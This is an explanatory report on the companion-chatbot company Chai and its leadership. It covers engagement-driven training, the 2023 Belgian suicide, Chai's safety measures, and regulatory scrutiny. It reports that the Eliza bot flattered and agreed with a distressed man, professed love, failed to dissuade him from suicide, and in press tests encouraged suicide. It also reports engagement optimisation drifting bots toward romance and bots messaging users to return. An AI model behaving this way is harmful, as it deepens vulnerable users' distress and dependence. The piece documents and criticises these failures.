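Even so, it exposes a weakness in the method. A reward model trained on whether users keep talking will score a shared delusion as highly as a good story if both keep them talking equally well. Romantic characters were among the first that Chai's users made. If chats with romantic messages tend to be longer on Chai too, training for length would push the bots towards romance without anyone at Chai deciding that romance was good for users.

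Chai could test this better than any outsider. It has already randomly assigned thousands of users to different systems and followed them for a month. It would only have to ask them how lonely they felt at the start and end, which it didn't do for either paper.

By July 2026, Beauchamp was describing two goals in a PR Newswire release: to delight customers, and to protect their long-term wellbeing and that of the community. Listing wellbeing as a separate goal is better than treating enjoyment as proof of it, but the release still describes the app as "designed to be the most engaging social AI".

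### Knowledge, reasoning and the proofs of 2026

Beauchamp was confident in human feedback and had a low opinion of machine reasoning. *Crowdsourcing the leap to Ten Trillion-Parameter AGI* (Lu, 2024), a post on Chai's blog, looked ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. When Latent Space asked Beauchamp for his updated thoughts a year later, he said AGI had moved further off. He repeated that progress follows an S-curve and levels off, and added that models had proved far worse at reasoning than people expected.

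Beauchamp compared a language model to a game in which the player builds a bridge and drops a car on it, and the program predicts what happens next. The model likewise produces the most likely continuation of a text, which he did not regard as reasoning. He thought people mistake knowledge for intelligence when a model can name the seventh US president, because it has stored a lot of information and can find the relevant piece. He thought contributors could add knowledge to such a system, as they do to Wikipedia, but very little intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Chaiverse's promise to crowdsource AGI.

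He saw search as one way models could still improve. AlphaGo, his exception to the S-curve, had surpassed people by searching through many possible lines of play, and he believed OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoned better because they did something similar. One of the hosts pointed out that OpenAI had never said so. Beauchamp expected such methods to make models "less bad at reasoning", but he thought they would always be best at storing and retrieving knowledge.

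That forecast now looks too pessimistic. In November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. They establish that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a function of a table of numbers, once the table gets large. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The models could not have retrieved the proof, because nobody had written one before. Beauchamp was right to allow for improvement, but "less bad" poorly describes a system that settles a question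 like this one.

The mistake weakens his forecast more than his case for human feedback. A computer can check a proof, so developers of mathematical AI know exactly what to reward. Nobody has a comparable check for a good conversation, and users' reactions are still the obvious place to start.

Beauchamp does not appear to have publicly revised his view of general AI since that interview. Chai's 2026 announcements have mostly been about revenue, hiring, computing power and safety.

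## Answering for Chai after a user's death, and on safety since

Chai's safety became news in March 2023, when a Belgian widow said one of its bots was responsible for her husband's death. The Belgian newspaper La Libre published her account on 28 March in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) and withheld the couple's names.

### The Belgian case

The man was in his thirties, had two young children and had been growing more anxious about climate change for about two years. According to his widow, he withdrew from his family and put all his hopes in technology. Six weeks before he died by suicide, he began talking to Eliza, a character on the Chai app, and soon he was talking to it morning and night.

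His widow found the conversations after he died, and La Libre's journalist read them. Eliza almost always agreed with the man, seemed to push him further into his fears, and wrote as though it loved him. According to the news agency Belga, he told the bot about his suicidal thoughts and it did not try to dissuade him. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist he had occasionally seen thought so too.

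Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, met the family and called the death a serious precedent. *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT*, a Brussels Times article whose headline names the wrong chatbot, reports that Michel wanted clear rules on who is responsible in such cases. He said publishers must not use technology to shirk their responsibilities, and he set up a working group on the EU's draft AI Act. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, blamed an extremely strong emotional dependence on the bot.

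Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert who teaches at Vlerick Business School, had also read the chats. She told Lovens (2023) in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* that drug makers must test for side effects before selling a medicine, while chatbot companies launch without such testing. She thought the bot should have stopped or warned the man as soon as suicide came up.

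De Ketelaere also suspected that people behind Eliza were inserting human dialogue for fun, and she mentioned "the dark web". She probably misunderstood. Chai was an ordinary phone app, the "developers" she had found were probably users writing characters, and a language model can produce human-sounding dialogue on its own. But her point about the missing warning is valid either way.

### What the founders said

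Beauchamp and Thomas Rialan, whom the press called his co-founder, answered questions for Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), which appeared two days after La Libre's report. One question was whose model was involved. Chai had started with GPT-J, a model from the research group EleutherAI, and trained it further, partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards replies people prefer.

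Rialan said it "wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model", because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Beauchamp said Chai had trained its AI on the "largest conversational dataset in the world". The published interview includes no comment from him on whether this tuning was at fault.

Rialan was right not to pass the blame on. EleutherAI released GPT-J without the safety training that OpenAI gave ChatGPT, so some of the danger was there from the start, but it was Chai that put the model into a companion app. Chai may also have been responsible for the character. Vice found that the app's default bot was named Eliza, but users had made others with the same name, and the reports do not establish which one the man used.

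Beauchamp talked mainly about Chai's response. He said the team had "worked around the clock" on a new feature from "the second we heard about this". Anyone who discussed something unsafe would now see "a helpful text underneath it", as on Twitter or Instagram. He said that with millions of users, Chai saw every kind of human behaviour, including people asking to marry the AI. He called it a tragedy to hear of someone having a bad experience.

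He described the company's aim as minimising harm while maximising what people got from "this model that they can love". In this case these aims conflicted. The widow's complaint was that her husband had become attached to something that agreed with him about everything.

### How quickly Chai acted, and what reporters found

Another Belgian newspaper, De Standaard, had tested the app before La Libre's story came out. An English translation, *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, describes how the newspaper's reporters created a bot and posed as a depressed user. The bot tried to cheer them up a few times but later encouraged suicide, and the app never suggested contacting a helpline.

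The reporters sent Rialan a screenshot. He replied that Chai was a very small team and that "it was never our intention to hurt people". A few days later he sent them a screenshot of the new warning.

Chai acted within days of hearing from De Standaard. Beauchamp's claim that it acted "the second we heard" is harder to check, because the reports do not give the date Chai learned of the death. Rialan's quoted reply was about the newspaper's test, so the screenshot may have prompted the feature as much as the death did.

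Beauchamp sent Vice a picture of the feature, showing a user who asked a bot what it thought of suicide and got a hotline number. When Vice's reporters tried the app, they could still get very harmful information by asking outright for help to die. Chai had not yet managed to stop the model from writing such replies, which is harder than putting a notice under them, because a notice needs only a detector and a stored message.

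### What is known about the cause

The conversations are well documented. La Libre's journalist read them, and two other newsrooms got dangerous replies from Chai's bots in their own tests. The man's widow and his psychiatrist inferred that he would have lived without Eliza. They knew him, but he had been in distress before he used the app. A year earlier his widow had urged him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him.

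Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish broadcaster VRT, had known about the case for weeks before La Libre published. Verheyden (2023) writes in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* that he asked an intermediary for the family whether the man had previously had psychological problems or psychosis, or had taken medication. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive, and VRT did not take part in the interview with the widow. Verheyden thought the published extracts showed a chatbot failing to stop the man, which does not establish that it caused his death.

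Eliza most likely made the user's dangerous state worse but was not its only cause. Chai failed either way, because an app that carries on as normal after a user mentions suicide is badly designed even if nobody dies. None of the coverage reports a lawsuit or prosecution against Chai over the death, and no legal finding has come to light.

### The safety paper of June 2023

Less than three months later, Chai published a paper on its safeguards, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), with Beauchamp as the last of four authors. It set out three principles: bots should produce harmless content, the system should behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, and Chai should keep records that let staff trace what went wrong.

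The most concrete safeguard was a test for new characters. Chai fed each one thousands of past conversations, collected its replies and ran them through an automatic safety classifier. If the replies looked unsafe, Chai kept the character off the platform. The test should catch a character that is vicious from the outset, but because it uses other people's conversations, it is much less likely to catch one that is pleasant to most people but becomes dangerous to one person over six weeks.

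To measure whether the platform was getting safer, Lu and colleagues counted words. Their daily score was

$$\text{score} = \frac{k}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of words in that day's conversations and $k$ is how many of them appear in a dictionary of words about hate, self-harm, sex and violence. The score fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. The authors took this as support for their view that the model was "safe to be deployed in real-world settings".

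That conclusion does not follow. A bot can tell a frightened man that he is right about everything without using a listed word, and it may well use one when referring him to a suicide helpline. The score is also an average over a large amount of text. According to the paper, traffic is about 2 million conversations a day of 500 words each, or a billion words. A conversation made up entirely of listed words would raise the score by only one part in 2 million. The score can show that the average chat has become less explicit, but it gives almost no information about rare and dangerous ones.

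The paper mentions neither the Belgian death nor the new crisis message. It says that Chai logged every conversation, so the company could presumably have reviewed what its model wrote to the man. Neither the paper nor Beauchamp's published answers describe such a review.

### Whether a safety test can be finished

In January 2025, Beauchamp told Latent Space that a safety filter was one of the few things Chai had needed a fixed test for. He said that Chai's models soon passed such tests and that "within a month, we don't need to use it anymore" because the issue had been addressed.

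There is a reasonable case for this, because once every candidate model gets full marks, a test can no longer help the team choose between them, and they would do better to write a harder one. Beauchamp was also talking off the cuff about how Chai improves its models, and he did not say that Chai had stopped caring about safety.

But a safety test should also catch new models that have got worse. Chai was going through at least 100 models a week. If each had a 1% chance of bringing back an old fault, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad model in a week's batch would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Chai's way of choosing models also made some faults likely to return. Users like it when the AI swears, so choosing models by popularity would tend to undo a filter against swearing.

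In a July 2026 Chai press release distributed by PR Newswire, Beauchamp said that every round of safety work begins with red-teaming, in which staff try to get past the safeguards on the live system.

### The Australian inquiry

On 16 October 2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent legal notices to Chai, Character.AI and two smaller companion companies to find out how they had protected children from July to September that year. eSafety reported their answers in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, released in March 2026, but did not run technical tests to verify them.

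More than two years after Beauchamp told Vice about the crisis message, eSafety found that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chai's answers are hard to reconcile with this finding. It said that it passed such messages to a separate model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". It also said that it was "rolling out" a system to refuse and redirect them, so the replies offering help may have started too late for eSafety to count them. That would still not explain the absence of the 2023 message, which Chai may have dropped or may not have mentioned.

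Chai had no robust age checks and took no action against users it found to be under its minimum age. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 1% had used Chai. That is only about 20 children, but the same share nationwide would be roughly 25,000.

The company counted 6.5 staff responsible for safety, including contractors and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. That is a large share of Chai's workforce but very few people for an app with about 2 million daily users.

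Chai also answered questions about its models. eSafety's percentages are consistent with a total of nine models. Three of them produced text, images or video that Chai should have been checking. Chai used a reward model to screen the output of two. An outside partner hosted the third and checked what users typed, but not what the model produced. Chai said that when users reported child sexual abuse material, it removed the material and banned the account, but it did not say that it alerted the authorities.

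Chai refused to use sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative, because it considered this "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". It tried to classify the user's intent instead. Its objection is fair, since a sad scene in a story does not mean that its author is in danger. But the Belgian conversations began with overpopulation and economic growth and only gradually turned mystical. A classifier would have to detect that change as well as an open request for something harmful.

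Users' complaints are unlikely to fill the gap, because someone who has come to trust a bot has little reason to report it. Chai confirmed 28 reports about self-harm worldwide in the three months, compared with 504 about pornography.

Chai told eSafety that, as of 8 March 2026, it no longer gave Australians free access. They could still download the app but had to subscribe to chat. The next day, the last of Australia's new codes on age-restricted material took effect. The codes require companion services to stop their bots from producing sexually explicit material or to check users' ages. Companies that defy a direction to comply risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

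A paywall will keep out many children, but it does not verify users' ages. eSafety nevertheless welcomed the companies' changes and announced no penalty against Chai. Its undated guide for parents, *Chai AI*, still calls the app "uncensored" and warns that bots may message offline users to ask them to come back.

### Apple's review in 2026

On 12 July 2026, Chai announced through PR Newswire that its app was "currently in the Apple App Store Review Process". Beauchamp called this version the safest Chai had ever released. Companies rarely issue press releases about routine updates, and Chai had more than $100 million of annual revenue to protect, so it may have been responding to an objection from Apple, or even to a removal. The review could also have been routine, since Apple reviews every new app and every update.

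No reliable account confirms that Apple removed the app or that it later returned. The release does not state that Apple had removed it or explain why the review mattered. Apple's listing and eSafety's guide both show an iPhone app, but neither is dated, so they do not establish whether it was removed or returned.

Chai had disappeared from the app stores before. In October 2023, PiunikaWeb (2023) reported that new users could not find the app in Apple's or Google's store, although existing users could still use it. Chai gave no reason for that removal either, but told a user it was temporary, and the app was back on Apple's store by 25 October.

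Beauchamp said Chai had added an "entirely new AI governance system" and tools for more human oversight to the new version, "shipped in record time". He gave no test results, so outsiders cannot judge whether this version was safer than earlier ones. Speed is also an odd thing to boast about in a safety system, because people need time to try to break it.

Apple's latest rule should change little for Chai, whose listing is already rated 18+. According to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026), apps whose virtual companions engage in sexual or romantic content must carry that rating, and developers have until 12 January 2027 to declare such features. At the time of the Australian inquiry, however, Apple enforced its ratings only on devices with parental controls on.

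### How Beauchamp speaks for the company

Beauchamp mostly speaks for Chai in founder interviews and company releases. Chai's July 2026 release, which lists the company as its author, is written like a journalist's interview with him. Its narrator "asked Mr. Beauchamp" about safety and was given an "exclusive look" at the new version, but did not ask why the app was under review.

Independent interviewers have not always pressed Beauchamp on safety either. The Latent Space hosts challenged him on technical points, but nobody mentioned the Belgian death during the 75-minute interview.

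Beauchamp's replies to Vice are the main record of him answering critical reporters. Belga also quotes Chai's founder, without naming him, as telling La Libre that the team was working to make the AI safer. When eSafety asked much more detailed questions in 2025, the published answers were attributed only to the company. Beauchamp has not publicly explained what happened to the crisis message he announced in 2023.
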